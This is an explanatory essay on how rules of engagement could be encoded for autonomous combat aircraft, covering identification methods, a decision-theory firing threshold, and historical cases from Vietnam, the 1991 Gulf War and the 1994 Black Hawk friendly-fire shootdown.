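# Encoded Rules of Engagement in Autonomous Combat Aircraft: Identification, Confusion and Lost Communications

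## What rules of engagement are and how a machine can apply them

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that state when, where, against whom and with what weapons a military force may fire. In air combat they matter most just before a missile launch, when a pilot or ground crew has a track (the moving mark that shows an object the radar is following) and little time to decide whether the object is an enemy, a friend or an airliner. Modern missiles can hit targets well beyond the distance at which anyone can see them, so the rules on identification largely determine how much of their missiles' range forces may use.

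Pilots and air-defence crews have long worked under rules of engagement. Uncrewed jets now need them too, as encoded rules, which software can test to permit or block an action. Some parts of a real set of rules are easy to encode, while others can hardly be encoded at all.

### Orders, law and policy

Rules of engagement (ROE) are a government's orders to its own forces. The law of armed conflict consists of treaties and customs that bind all parties to a war. Among other things, it forbids attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage. *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), published after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement" in March 2026, notes that ROE must always comply with the laws of war. But they are often stricter than the law.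 The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference for US military lawyers, lists political and operational purposes for ROE as well as the legal one. For example, a government may put some targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or to avoid provoking an opponent into a wider war.

A shot can therefore be lawful and still break the rules. For example, ROE may forbid firing at a target beyond visual range or across an international boundary, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017). (A new edition came out in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.) An enemy fighter forty miles away is still a lawful target, but the commander has judged that the risk of a mistake is too high at that distance.

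*Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) describes United States rules of engagement as a standing baseline that commanders tailor to the mission, the geography and the threat. The baseline is the Standing Rules of Engagement of 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with large parts blacked out. The Secretary of Defense approves it and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues it. The combatant commands, which Just Security describes as the four-star headquarters that oversee operations in each theatre, add their own measures. Commanders further down may tighten the rules, but they must report to the Secretary any restriction they place on rules he has approved. Aircrew usually find the resulting rules in the "special instructions" that accompany the order assigning their flights.

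### Self-defence, hostile act and hostile intent

Under the standing rules, US forces may fire on a target because of what it is or what it does. Once an authorised official has declared a force hostile, US units may attack its members without waiting for them to act, unless they are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. The main problem for a pilot is then identification. The declaration covers an enemy air force as a whole, so someone still has to decide that a particular track belongs to it, and this decision is the hostile declaration of the track.

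When no enemy has been declared, the reason for using force must come from the other side's conduct. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others it has designated. It also includes force that directly impedes the mission of U.S. forces. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and commanders at any level may judge whether force is imminent from all the facts they have at the time.

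Unit commanders keep the right and the obligation to defend their units, whatever limits apply to the mission. Software that blocks every shot outside a fixed set of permissions therefore also blocks shots that a human commander would have a duty to take. An exception for self-defence would require the program to recognise hostile intent, which is the hardest test in the document. It is also unclear whose self-defence this would be. The standing rules give the right to unit commanders and military members, and an uncrewed aircraft is neither, though it may be protecting people who are.

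Lawyers and soldiers disagree about how far the conduct test should extend. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) argues that many soldiers mistake self-defence for the legal basis of force in war because the standing rules contain a single test for targeting people by their conduct. A programmer who made the same mistake would write software that waits for a hostile act from an enemy it could lawfully attack at once. Gaston (2017) found that most European countries base self-defence on domestic law and interpret it narrowly, which limits how their soldiers can respond to ambiguous or indirect threats. Two allies flying the same uncrewed aircraft might therefore need to program it with different self-defence rules.

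### Weapons control status

Air-defence forces reduce part of their rules of engagement to a setting called the weapons control status, which has three values. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any track they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at tracks they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

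"Free" and "tight" differ in how they treat an unknown track. The shooter may fire on it under "free", so friendly aircraft must prove who they are, but under "tight" the shooter must first establish that it is an enemy. The right of self-defence applies under every setting, according to U.S. Air Force doctrine, although special instructions normally specify whether it extends to the defence of others. A computer can store the status as a single variable, but determining whether a track has been "identified" is harder.

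### The conditions that software would test

An engagement rule consists of conditions on identity, authority, place and time, and expected harm to others. The software would need to determine that each condition is met before launching a weapon.

Limits on place and time are the easiest rules to encode. The standing rules already give each supplemental measure a number, and some measures take a parameter. In one sample message for a fictional border conflict between two countries, Yellow and Purple, measure 257 has the entry "50 NM", which means US forces must stay at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. A navigation system with a map can check this. Under a later message in the same exercise, US forces must discourage a third country, Orange, from reigniting the fighting, by all means short of armed force. This order is harder to encode because no instrument can measure whether a turn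 towards an Orange ship discourages its captain or provokes him.

Authority is also fairly easy for software to check. It can verify whether a valid message from the right commander has released the weapon, and whether the release has expired. The main distinction in US policy, between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, rests on this condition. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The Department of Defense tells staffs to number their ROE messages and ensure that only the latest is in use throughout the force, but an aircraft that took off with yesterday's rules and cannot receive today's may correctly apply an outdated permission.

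Engineers can estimate where a missile and its debris will fall, and radar can show an airliner nearby. But a person has to judge, either at the time or in advance when setting a limit, how much harm to others would be excessive given what the shot would achieve.

Identity and intent mix measurement and judgement the most. A radar can measure a track's speed, height and heading, and a warning receiver can detect a fire-control radar. But the standing rules' chapter on air operations warns that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". Commanders are asked to consider whether the aircraft might be civilian, in distress, lost, hijacked or carrying a defector. In each case, its approach could look the same on radar as an attack.

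*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, the vast majority of them caused by human error. In many of the misidentifications, someone had read hostile intent into behaviour that had another explanation. Most of the incidents involved people and buildings on the ground, so the proportions may differ in air combat, but the same kind of error clearly can occur there. This is some reason to want software that checks a human's inference, but much less reason to let software make the inference alone, since it would start from the same observed behaviour.

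Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles* describes a similar distinction in a recent US handbook on defence against drones. The handbook reserves "automation" for routine and repetitive tasks and holds that ROE, civilian risk and legal accountability must limit autonomy, with more latitude in combat than at home. After sorting the conditions in this way, designers must still decide what the software does when an input is missing.

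### What identification can prove

The standing rules direct US forces to identify unknown aircraft by any means available, including visual recognition, radio contact, comparison with flight plans, electronic interrogation and analysis of the track. These methods establish different facts, so an encoded rule that marks an aircraft "identified" whichever method was used will produce errors.

Electronic interrogation means identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an interrogator sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on the other aircraft sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the current code to produce it. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile, so IFF alone cannot identify an enemy. A friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder is broken, its code is wrong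 or its receiver is jammed. Airliners cannot give the military reply, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that many small friendly drones carry no IFF and look similar or identical to the enemy's.

Non-cooperative target recognition (NCTR) needs no reply from the aircraft. It compares the aircraft's radar echo, or another signature, with a stored library. One technique uses the pattern that the spinning blades at the front of a jet engine put on the echo, which differs between engine types. This works only if the radar has a suitable view of the blades and the library contains a matching entry. Even a perfect match identifies only the type of aircraft. Iran and the US Navy both flew the F-14 for more than twenty-five years, and a radar that correctly recognised an F-14 in that period could not have shown whether it was Iranian or American.

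Visual identification (VID) requires a human, or a camera under human review, to see and recognise the target before firing. At close range it can establish type, nationality and sometimes condition, such as damage or lowered landing gear. When feasible, US forces intercept aircraft that they cannot otherwise identify so that a pilot can look at them. Against an enemy with long-range missiles, this means the fighter cannot use its own missiles at long range and must fly within range of the enemy's. Poor light, distance and similar silhouettes can also cause mistakes. Devitt and colleagues note that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot who is looking through an infrared camera. Their example is the red cross on a hospital, but the same is true of a painted national insignia.

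Flight plans and track analysis also help identify aircraft. An aircraft in the agreed corridor, at the agreed height and time, is probably friendly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the use of such agreed routes, heights and times procedural control, and contrast it with positive control, in which controllers identify, track and direct aircraft electronically. Losing communications can badly degrade positive control, so a force then relies more on corridors and schedules. These can mislead, because an enemy can fly down a friendly corridor and a damaged friendly aircraft may have to leave it.

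### The firing threshold

No single method settles the matter in every case, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Devitt and colleagues argue that decision-makers in war may act once the evidence passes a threshold and the risk of inaction looks greater than the risk of action, and that the threshold should rise with the humanitarian risk. They give no formula for this, but elementary decision theory provides one.

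Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, *F* the cost of shooting a friend and *E* the cost of sparing an enemy. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *E*. Firing is the better choice when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *E*

The rule is to fire only if the odds that the track is hostile exceed the harm of shooting a friend divided by the harm of sparing an enemy. If shooting a friend is a hundred times worse than sparing an enemy, the odds must be better than 100 to 1, which is a probability of about 99 per cent.

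Each report multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by a factor, which is the probability of that report if the track is hostile divided by its probability if the track is friendly. The following numbers are illustrative, and no air force has published them. Suppose the track's origin and course suggest prior odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1, and the track does not answer IFF. If enemies never answer and friends fail to answer one time in twenty, silence has a factor of 20. An NCTR reading then matches an enemy type. If the radar gives such a reading for 70 per cent of enemies and 7 per cent of friends, the reading has a factor of 10.

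| Evidence (illustration) | Calculation | Odds hostile | Decision at a cost ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF silence alone | 70/30 × 20 | about 47 to 1 | Hold |
| IFF silence and an independent NCTR match | 70/30 × 20 × 10 | about 467 to 1 | Fire |
| The same two reports in fog | 70/30 × 3 × 3 | 21 to 1 | Hold |
| IFF silence and a copy of that report | 70/30 × 20 × 1 | about 47 to 1 | Hold |

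At odds of 47 to 1, the track is almost 98 per cent likely to be hostile. Firing on a non-hostile aircraft is weighted 100 times as heavily as letting an enemy go, so the remaining 2 per cent chance of error still makes the expected harm of firing about twice that of holding fire.

Fog, short for the fog of war, means information that is missing, late, wrong or conflicting. If jamming and damage leave a third of friendly transponders silent, the factor for silence is only 3. If the radar now gives an enemy reading for 60 per cent of enemies and 20 per cent of friends, the factor for an NCTR match also falls to 3. The screen would show the same two reports as before, but the right decision would be the opposite. Software that kept the factors from peacetime testing would still calculate odds of 467 to 1.

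Suppose a control aircraft labels the track hostile only because the fighter has already passed on the IFF silence. This copied report would have arrived whether the track was friendly or not, so its factor is 1 and the odds stay at 47 to 1. A program that treated the label as independent evidence with a factor of 10 would calculate odds of 467 to 1 and fire. It would put the chance of killing a friend at about 1 in 468, when it was really about 1 in 48. A second interrogator can cause the same problem without copying, because a dead transponder will not answer any interrogator. This is why Devitt and colleagues stress the independence and diversity of sources, which both matter in Bayesian reasoning. A partly independent source may still help, since any remaining factor above about 2.1 after the IFF silence would raise the odds above 100 to 1.

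The result is also sensitive to the prior odds. If only one track in a hundred is an enemy, the same two independent reports, which together multiply the odds by 200, raise the odds that a track is an enemy to only about 2 to 1, and roughly one shot in three would hit a friend. A force that has most of the aircraft in the sky therefore needs far better identification than one that is badly outnumbered.

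Finally, sensors cannot measure the cost ratio. If the unknown aircraft may be about to sink a ship, sparing it would do more harm, so a commander might set the ratio at 20, and IFF silence alone would then justify a shot. With airliners nearby, the ratio might be 1,000, and odds of 467 to 1 would still be too low. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, which is often the best choice when another sensor will have a reading in ten seconds and the worst when the enemy's missile will arrive in eight. Whether US forces use any such numerical threshold is not public. In the released copy of the standing rules, the conditions under which aircrews may engage an airborne object are blacked out.

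## The visual identification rule from Vietnam to the 1991 Gulf War

American fighter crews over North Vietnam usually had to see an aircraft before they fired at it, even though their main fighter, the F-4 Phantom, carried the AIM-7 Sparrow, a missile that could hit targets more than ten miles away. The Sparrow homes on the echo of the launching fighter's radar beam, so a crew can fire it at night or through cloud, and from ahead of or behind the target. Its designers in the 1950s meant it for use against Soviet bombers flying high and straight towards American cities or fleets. According to *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015), the designers assumed that controllers would steer the fighters towards the bombers and would know where other friendly aircraft were. A crew could then fire from ten nautical miles or more at whatever its radar had found.

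Over North Vietnam the targets were small, agile MiGs at medium or low altitude, often too far away or too low for American ground and ship radars to detect. On a given day a few of them might be airborne among hundreds of American aircraft. The electronics of the 1960s failed often, so an aircraft that did not answer IFF was probably a friend with a failed transponder. *The Shootdown of Trigger 4*, an official Air Force study (Harmer and Anderegg, 2001), recounts that crews soon concluded that Sparrow shots beyond visual range (BVR) often endangered other Americans more than the enemy. Air Force and Navy crews went back to identifying targets by sight.

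Stillion attributes the restriction first to the crews' own reluctance to fire without seeing the target, and adds that rules of engagement reinforced this reluctance at some times and places by requiring visual identification. Looser rules would probably have changed little while crews expected to hit friendly aircraft.

### The time in which a fighter may not fire

A simple calculation gives the cost of the rule in seconds. Let *R* be the range at which the missile is usable, *r* the range at which the pilot can recognise the target, and *v* the speed at which the two aircraft approach each other. The fighter has a usable missile but no permission to fire for

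*t* = (*R* − *r*) / *v*

Suppose the missile is usable at 20 km, the pilot recognises the target by eye at 3 km, and the aircraft close head-on at 500 metres per second, or about 970 knots. The pilot then has to hold fire for 34 seconds (17,000 m ÷ 500 m/s).

That is long enough for two shots in succession. If a missile closes on its target at 1,000 metres per second, one launched at 20 km arrives 20 seconds later, when the two aircraft are 10 km apart. If the crew see that it has missed, they can launch another, which arrives when the aircraft are 5 km apart.

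The visual rule leaves the crew very little time. When the aircraft are 3 km apart, they will pass each other in six seconds. A missile also has a minimum range, because it needs distance to arm and start steering. Stillion gives about 2,500 feet (760 metres) for the early heat-seeking missiles. If a radar missile fired head-on needs 1.5 km, the pilot has three seconds to recognise the other aircraft, decide and fire.

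Three kilometres is a reasonable estimate of visual range. A pilot who hasn't been told where to look can reliably detect an approaching fighter only at about 1.5 to 2.5 nautical miles (2.8 to 4.6 km), because sharp central vision covers a cone about two degrees wide. Stillion estimates that a pilot searching a modest sector of sky has a 1 in 450 chance, at each glance, of spotting an aircraft seven nautical miles away. Radar helps by showing the pilot where to look. *Promise and Reality* (Higby, 2005), an Air War College paper critical of long-range missiles, cites one analyst who puts the daylight limit of visual range at five nautical miles. Recognition at that distance would cut the 34 seconds to about 21, but detecting an aircraft is easier than telling whether it is a MiG or a Phantom.

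During the 34 seconds that an American crew held fire, a MiG coming head-on generally could not shoot either, because the North Vietnamese fought with guns and heat-seeking missiles, and the early heat-seekers worked only from behind. But by waiting, the Americans gave up their opening shots and then had to fight at close range, in a large aircraft that turned poorly and, in several versions, had no built-in gun. Against an enemy with a similar radar missile, they would also have been under fire for most of the 34 seconds.

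### The Sparrow's record

The table gives Higby's counts of radar-guided missiles, nearly all of them Sparrows, fired by American aircraft.

| Campaign | Fired | Kills | Fired BVR | BVR kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1965–68 | 321 | 26 | 33 | 0 |
| Vietnam, 1971–73 | 276 | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 88 | 24 | Unknown, at most 59 | 5 certain, 16 at most |

Stillion gives slightly different figures for Vietnam. In the first campaign, 27 of 340 Sparrows hit (8 per cent), and in the second, 29 of 272 did (11 per cent). Tests before the war had led the services to expect a hit rate of 71 per cent.

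American crews took 61 BVR shots in the two Vietnam campaigns and made two kills, a rate of about 3 per cent. Higby gives a rate of 6.6 per cent for four wars, two of them fought by Israel, but he counts the two Israeli kills and omits the nine Israeli shots. With all 70 shots included, the rate is 5.7 per cent. He also notes a slight possibility that one of the two American kills was a friendly Phantom.

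### How much of the failure was due to the rule

By Higby's counts, crews in Vietnam fired 536 Sparrow missiles within visual range, where they had already satisfied the visual rule, and scored 54 kills. About nine in ten shots therefore failed for reasons unrelated to permission to fire. Many missiles malfunctioned. The crew also had to keep the fighter's nose pointed at the target until the missile arrived, and the radar beam could trigger the target's warning receiver, prompting its pilot to turn hard to escape.

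The rule may have caused some of these failures, since it pushed a missile meant for distant bombers into close, turning fights, but shots from beyond visual range did no better. None of the 33 in the first campaign hit anything, although with so few shots the true success rate could have been as high as about 9 per cent, the rate crews achieved within visual range. If a flight of four Phantoms had fired its full load of sixteen Sparrows from beyond visual range, at the success rate of 1971–73, it could have expected about one kill.

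Counts of shots and kills do not measure the rule's full disadvantage. Higby grants that even a missed long-range shot can make the enemy react, lose the initiative and present an easier target. Stillion says that the Phantom's mere ability to fire from beyond visual range influenced North Vietnamese tactics and made the MiGs less effective. Looser rules might have increased this effect.

Training also made a difference. By 1968 the kill ratio between Phantoms and MiGs was nearly one to one, according to *The Phantom Menace*, a history thesis (Hankins, 2013). The United States then halted the bombing until 1972. During the pause, the Navy set up the school known as Top Gun to train crews for air combat, while the Air Force put its effort into new equipment. When the fighting resumed, the Navy's results improved and the Air Force's kill ratio got worse. Both services flew the Phantom, so the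 aircraft cannot explain the difference. However, they flew in different areas and under different controllers, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of training.

A kill ratio also counts one's own losses, and the firing rule had little effect on those. In 112 engagements that the Air Force studied after the war, 80 per cent of the aircrew who were shot down had been unaware of the attack. Permission to fire early would not have helped a crew that did not know an enemy was behind it, but a warning would have. According to Hankins, a ground radar system improved results in the last three months of the 1972 campaign more than Top Gun had, possibly because it gave crews that warning.

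The harm from the rule itself therefore lay in the shots that crews never took. Most of those shots would have failed anyway, because the missile killed about one time in ten. With a reliable missile, the same rule would have prevented many more kills.

### Combat Tree

The Air Force addressed the identification problem with a device called Combat Tree. Israel had recovered Soviet transponders from MiGs shot down in 1967, and American engineers used them to build an interrogator for the Phantom. The device could listen passively as a MiG's transponder replied to its own ground controllers, or it could trigger a reply by sending the interrogation signal itself. Some F-4Ds had it by 1971. Stillion says that it could identify a MiG at up to 60 nautical miles, three times the distance at which the Phantom's radar could detect one.

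An enemy transponder reply was much stronger evidence than IFF silence, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not send one. Combat Tree therefore removed the most common source of error and much of the reason for the visual rule. According to Harmer and Anderegg, a crew could take a BVR shot only if it had identified a MiG with Combat Tree and was certain that no friendly aircraft were ahead. The second condition was often harder to meet, because Navy and Air Force fighters entered from different directions and on different radio frequencies, targets sometimes changed at the last minute, and flights became separated in bad weather.

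In practice, pilots could fire without visual identification when equipment and a controller could identify the target for them. According to an article on the magazine site Magzter, the leader of Oyster flight, a group of Phantoms waiting for MiGs on 10 May 1972, had Combat Tree and flew under a "missile-free" condition that did not require visual identification. Red Crown, the Navy's radar control ship, could also clear pilots to fire. In a pilot's account on This Day in Aviation, Red Crown cleared Crafty flight to fire at 16 miles, and the pilot first saw the MiG's exhaust flame at 10.

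Combat Tree depended on the enemy keeping his transponder on. A post in an online forum thread, *qrc 248 and combat tree an apx 81*, claims that American crews gave the device away by calling out contacts over the radio at 50 to 60 nautical miles, and that the North Vietnamese, who were listening, then began to switch their transponders on only at critical moments. A forum post is weak evidence, but the vulnerability it describes is real, because an enemy who learns which signal identifies him can stop sending it.

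A fight on 29 July 1972 exposed another weakness. Four Phantoms with the callsign Cadillac went to intercept MiG-21s north-east of Hanoi. Only the leader had Combat Tree. His weapons officer followed one group of MiGs by their transponders but could not lock the radar on them until they were about 10 miles away, so the radar delayed the shot more than the rule did. Just as Cadillac reached a firing position, a wingman radioed that he had been "hit", and in the confusion the MiGs moved off the edge of the radar screen. While searching for them, the weapons officer locked on to a different group without realising it. The leader asked Red Crown whether the target was an enemy, and the controller said it was. The leader fired two Sparrows and destroyed a MiG that he never saw, though two of his wingmen did.

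Soon afterwards, members of the flight saw a friendly Phantom, Trigger 4, spinning to the ground in flames. Some pilots suspected that Cadillac's leader had shot it down, and an Air Force Reserve colonel who researched the case in the 1990s thought this "highly probable". The Air Force then set up the team behind Harmer and Anderegg's study. The team synchronised five cockpit tapes, interviewed fifteen people at length and obtained declassified intelligence. It concluded that a MiG-21 had shot down Trigger 4, but it never found the film from the Cadillac leader's radar screen, which might have shown the Combat Tree readings.

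On this account, the rule worked partly by luck. The crew had changed targets without knowing it, and a controller can vouch only for the aircraft he believes the pilot is asking about. The new group also happened to be MiGs. If it had been American, the controller might still have given the same answer.

The Air Force also tried to extend the range of visual identification. Later F-4Es carried TISEO, a stabilised telescope with a television camera that the crew could point along the radar beam. Stillion says crews could use it to identify another fighter at 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) or more. In the earlier illustration, with the same missile and rule, recognition at 18.5 km cuts the time in which the fighter may not fire from 34 seconds to 3. However, the telescope did not work in cloud.

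### The 1991 rules

By 1991 the United States could give its pilots far more evidence about distant aircraft. Most of it came from the E-3 Sentry, an Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS) aircraft with a long-range radar and a crew of thirteen to nineteen controllers and other specialists. From three orbits over Saudi Arabia and one over Turkey, E-3 crews could detect aircraft during their take-off runs at about three-quarters of Iraq's air bases. They could then identify an aircraft as an enemy simply because they had watched it leave an Iraqi runway.

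Stillion describes the coalition's rule as having two routes to a shot:

- If an E-3 crew had declared the target hostile, a fighter pilot could fire without any further identification.
- If it had not, the pilot needed two independent sources of identification. Only the F-15C could meet this requirement alone, because it had both NCTR and an IFF interrogator. Other fighters needed help from outside the cockpit.

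Higby adds that someone still had to establish that no friendly aircraft were in the area. With *D* for the controller's declaration, *N* for an enemy reading from NCTR, *I* for no friendly reply to IFF and *C* for clear airspace, the rule for an F-15C comes to

fire only if (*D* or (*N* and *I*)) and *C*

A computer could test this expression instantly, but establishing that *D* refers to the same aircraft as the radar lock, or that *C* is true, is as hard as it was for Cadillac's crew.

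Higby and Stillion differ slightly on who could use the rule. Higby says that only Air Force F-15Cs were cleared to fire beyond visual range, because they had non-cooperative target recognition. In Stillion's version, any coalition fighter could fire once AWACS declared the target hostile. The results fit Higby's narrower reading but do not prove it. Navy and Marine fighters fired 21 Sparrows and scored only one kill, which was within visual range.

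The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey, Volume IV* (1993) describes an engagement on the first night of the war in which AWACS identified the enemy aircraft before the F-15Cs attacked. AWACS told Citgo flight, a group of four F-15Cs, that "bandits", meaning known enemies, were taking off from Mudaysis airfield. The flight leader locked on to one of the groups and destroyed a Mirage F-1 with one Sparrow missile.

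Penzoil flight, also four F-15Cs, had reached the area first. A new contact appeared at 35 nautical miles, and the controllers could not tell whether it was friendly, hostile or neither, because friendly aircraft had recently flown through the same area. They never declared it hostile. A Penzoil pilot locked on at 30 nautical miles and asked whether any friendly aircraft were at that altitude. AWACS answered no. He decided for himself that the aircraft was an enemy, fired a Sparrow head-on and shot down a MiG-29. Censors have removed the passages on how he identified the aircraft, so the published history does not show whether he met the two-source test or which sources he used.

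Coalition pilots shot down 33 Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War, and no coalition fighter shot down a friendly aircraft. Stillion counts 16 of the 33 engagements as beyond visual range (BVR). Higby accepts only five BVR kills as certain, because the official survey's wording could mean that some of the long-range missiles missed and the pilots then shot down their targets at closer range. Three of the five were at 13 nautical miles, and the other two were at night, at 16 and 8.5 nautical miles. American crews had made fewer than five BVR kills in the whole of the Vietnam War.

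Air Force crews fired 67 Sparrows, for which Stillion counts 34 hits and Higby 23 kills. Both counts can be right, since two missiles may hit the same aircraft. Stillion also gives a hit rate of 79 per cent for the BVR engagements, 22 hits from 28 missiles. That rate includes hits on debris, and it comes from interviews about successful engagements, so it leaves out any pilot who fired at long range and hit nothing.

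### Better identification or an easier war

The 1991 rule was no easier to satisfy on thin evidence than the Vietnam rule, which is consistent with the view that better identification made BVR combat usable. Silence on IFF was never enough by itself to identify an enemy, and a silent aircraft was about as likely to be friendly as it had been over Vietnam. On the fourth day, coalition aircraft flew almost 800 combat sorties over Iraq and the Iraqis flew 25. If one IFF set in twenty failed, as Stillion assumes, about 40 friendly aircraft were silent that day, more than the total number of Iraqi sorties. He estimates that a silent aircraft had about an even chance of being friendly over the campaign's early days.

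If pilots had relied only on the lack of an IFF reply, at those odds the chance of sixteen kills with no friend among them would have been 1 in 65,536. For Higby's five certain kills alone, it would have been 1 in 32. Pilots were using something beyond IFF to tell friends from enemies. But the record does not show that their method was nearly perfect, because even an error rate of one friend in every six kills would have produced sixteen kills with no friend among them about one time in twenty.

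Better identification cannot explain why more of the missiles hit. The identification rule hardly affected the Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile that crews normally fired within sight of the target, yet its hit rate rose from 19 per cent in the 1972 campaign to 67 per cent in 1991, excluding launches by mistake. The Sparrow's rose from 11 to 51 per cent. Solid-state electronics, better training and a weaker enemy helped both missiles. Better identification gave crews more chances to fire from a distance, but those chances were worth taking only because the Sparrow had become reliable. Stillion's comparison with Vietnam is much better evidence for the combined effect of better identification and a more reliable missile than for the effect of identification alone.

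Higby objects that BVR combat worked best where it was least needed. The Iraqi air force had no chance of controlling even part of the sky for long, so the E-3s could stay in their orbits. Iraqi pilots did not turn away when a radar locked on to them, either because their warning receivers failed or because nobody had trained them to. The Mirage that Citgo's leader shot down did not manoeuvre. In January 1999, American fighters with permission to fire launched six radar-guided missiles, including a newer type, at two Iraqi MiG-25s in the southern no-fly zone, and all six missed.

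The objection goes a little too far for the first days of the war. Half of the sixteen BVR engagements took place in the first three days, when Iraqi fighters were still flying defensive patrols and coalition pilots were winning by about eleven to one. The objection is strong on AWACS, however. In 27 of the 33 engagements, AWACS found and identified the target before the fighters had detected it, on average when it was still more than 70 nautical miles away, and controllers passed this on by voice radio. During the Vietnam War, the EC-121, an older radar aircraft, eventually received equipment like Combat Tree that could interrogate MiGs at up to 175 miles. But according to Stillion, it had too few controllers and lacked the radio links to pass the information reliably to fighters over North Vietnam.

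Iraq did not cut those links in 1991. Had it jammed the radios or driven the E-3s back, no pilot could have relied on the E-3s to identify a target, and under Stillion's version of the rule only the F-15C could still have fired at long range on its own. An F-16, which had no NCTR, would have had to close until its pilot could see the target, much as a Phantom did in 1966. Even with working radios, controllers might not know which friendly aircraft were in the air. In 1994, American F-15s with AWACS support shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq.

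## Friendly fire by fighter pilots: Iraq 1994 and Kuwait 2026

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15Cs shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The rules required the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight before firing, and both pilots flew past them to look. The weather was clear, the helicopters were no threat to the fighters, and an AWACS crew was controlling the airspace.

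The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, in which the United States and its allies protected the Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. An Air Force accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses in six weeks. Congress later asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), its audit agency, to review the board's work. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) accepted most of the board's account but disagreed about the IFF codes and who could have stopped the attack.

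### Eight minutes over northern Iraq

Each day's first fighters had to search the zone with radar before any other aircraft entered it. The Army's helicopters worked partly outside this system. The daily flight schedule listed "as required" instead of their flying times. On 14 April the helicopters were already in the zone when the F-15s arrived, and the F-15 pilots did not know they were there.

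| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:12 | The helicopters enter mountains and disappear from the AWACS screens |
| 10:21 | The AWACS controllers remove the symbols that marked the helicopters as friendly |
| 10:22 | The lead F-15 pilot reports a slow, low contact 40 miles away; the controller answers "clear there", meaning he sees nothing |
| About 10:23 | The AWACS starts to receive the helicopters' IFF replies again, on and off |
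| 10:25 | The pilot reports the contact again at 20 miles; the controller now sees it too but does not say that it may be friendly |
| About 10:26 to 10:28 | The AWACS receives the helicopters' IFF replies without a break |
| 10:28 | The lead pilot flies past and calls "Tally two Hinds" |
| 10:30 | The lead pilot fires at the rear helicopter, and his wingman then fires at the other |

"Tally" means that a pilot sees the target, and "Hind" is the NATO name for the Mi-24, a Soviet-built attack helicopter that Iraq flew.

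### The IFF replies

An F-15 could interrogate another aircraft in four IFF modes. Mode I had 32 possible codes, while Mode II had 4,096 and identified an individual aircraft. Nobody used Mode III in the zone. Mode IV was encrypted and gave the most reliable evidence that an aircraft was friendly.

The Black Hawks were sending the correct Mode II codes but the wrong Mode I code, the one for flights outside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots told investigators that they routinely did the same and that nobody had corrected them. Under the operation's standing orders, Modes II and IV were the main means of identifying friendly aircraft, but the lead pilot had told his wingman before take-off that they would use Modes I and IV.

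GAO found that the president of the accident board was mistaken in concluding that the wrong code explained why the F-15s received no Mode I reply. At the settings the lead pilot described for two of his attempts, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. Tests found no fault in his equipment that would explain the missing replies, although the wingman's set could not display Mode IV replies from the test equipment. One helicopter's transponder burned completely. The other had been switched on, but the laboratory could not tell whether it was fully working. The AWACS was receiving Mode I and II replies from the same helicopters at the time, and neither the Air Force nor GAO could explain why the fighters were not.

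The lead pilot may also have received one friendly reply. On the day of the shootdown, he said his first interrogation had produced a positive Mode IV reply. Nine days later, he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second and that he had taken it for an equipment "anomaly".

A brief reply of this kind is still evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Suppose, for illustration, that one friend in ten gives a flash of Mode IV followed by silence, because mountains or a fault interrupt the signal, and that one enemy in 250 appears to do so because of a stray signal. Seeing this pattern would divide the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 25, so odds of 10 to 1 that it was an enemy would become 5 to 2 that it was a friend. The continued silence is not further evidence of hostility, because both rates already include it.

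### The silent control aircraft

The helicopter crews could not hear the fighters because the two groups were on different radio frequencies. The AWACS crew could have relayed messages between them. According to a summary of the accident report in Stars and Stripes (1994), this crew was on its first mission in the region, and its commander had flown only once in the previous three months and was not qualified for the duty. The crew also believed it was not responsible for controlling Army helicopters.

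An officer aboard the AWACS, the Airborne Command Element, represented the director of air operations and could order fighters to stop an attack. The accident board cited a former commander who said the officer lacked this authority, but GAO found that the board already had better testimony that he did have it. Standing orders also required pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to this officer. About a week earlier, he or a colleague in the same post had ordered F-15 pilots to break off an attack, and they had at first ignored him. The director of operations then reminded the F-15 detachment that the officer's decisions were final.

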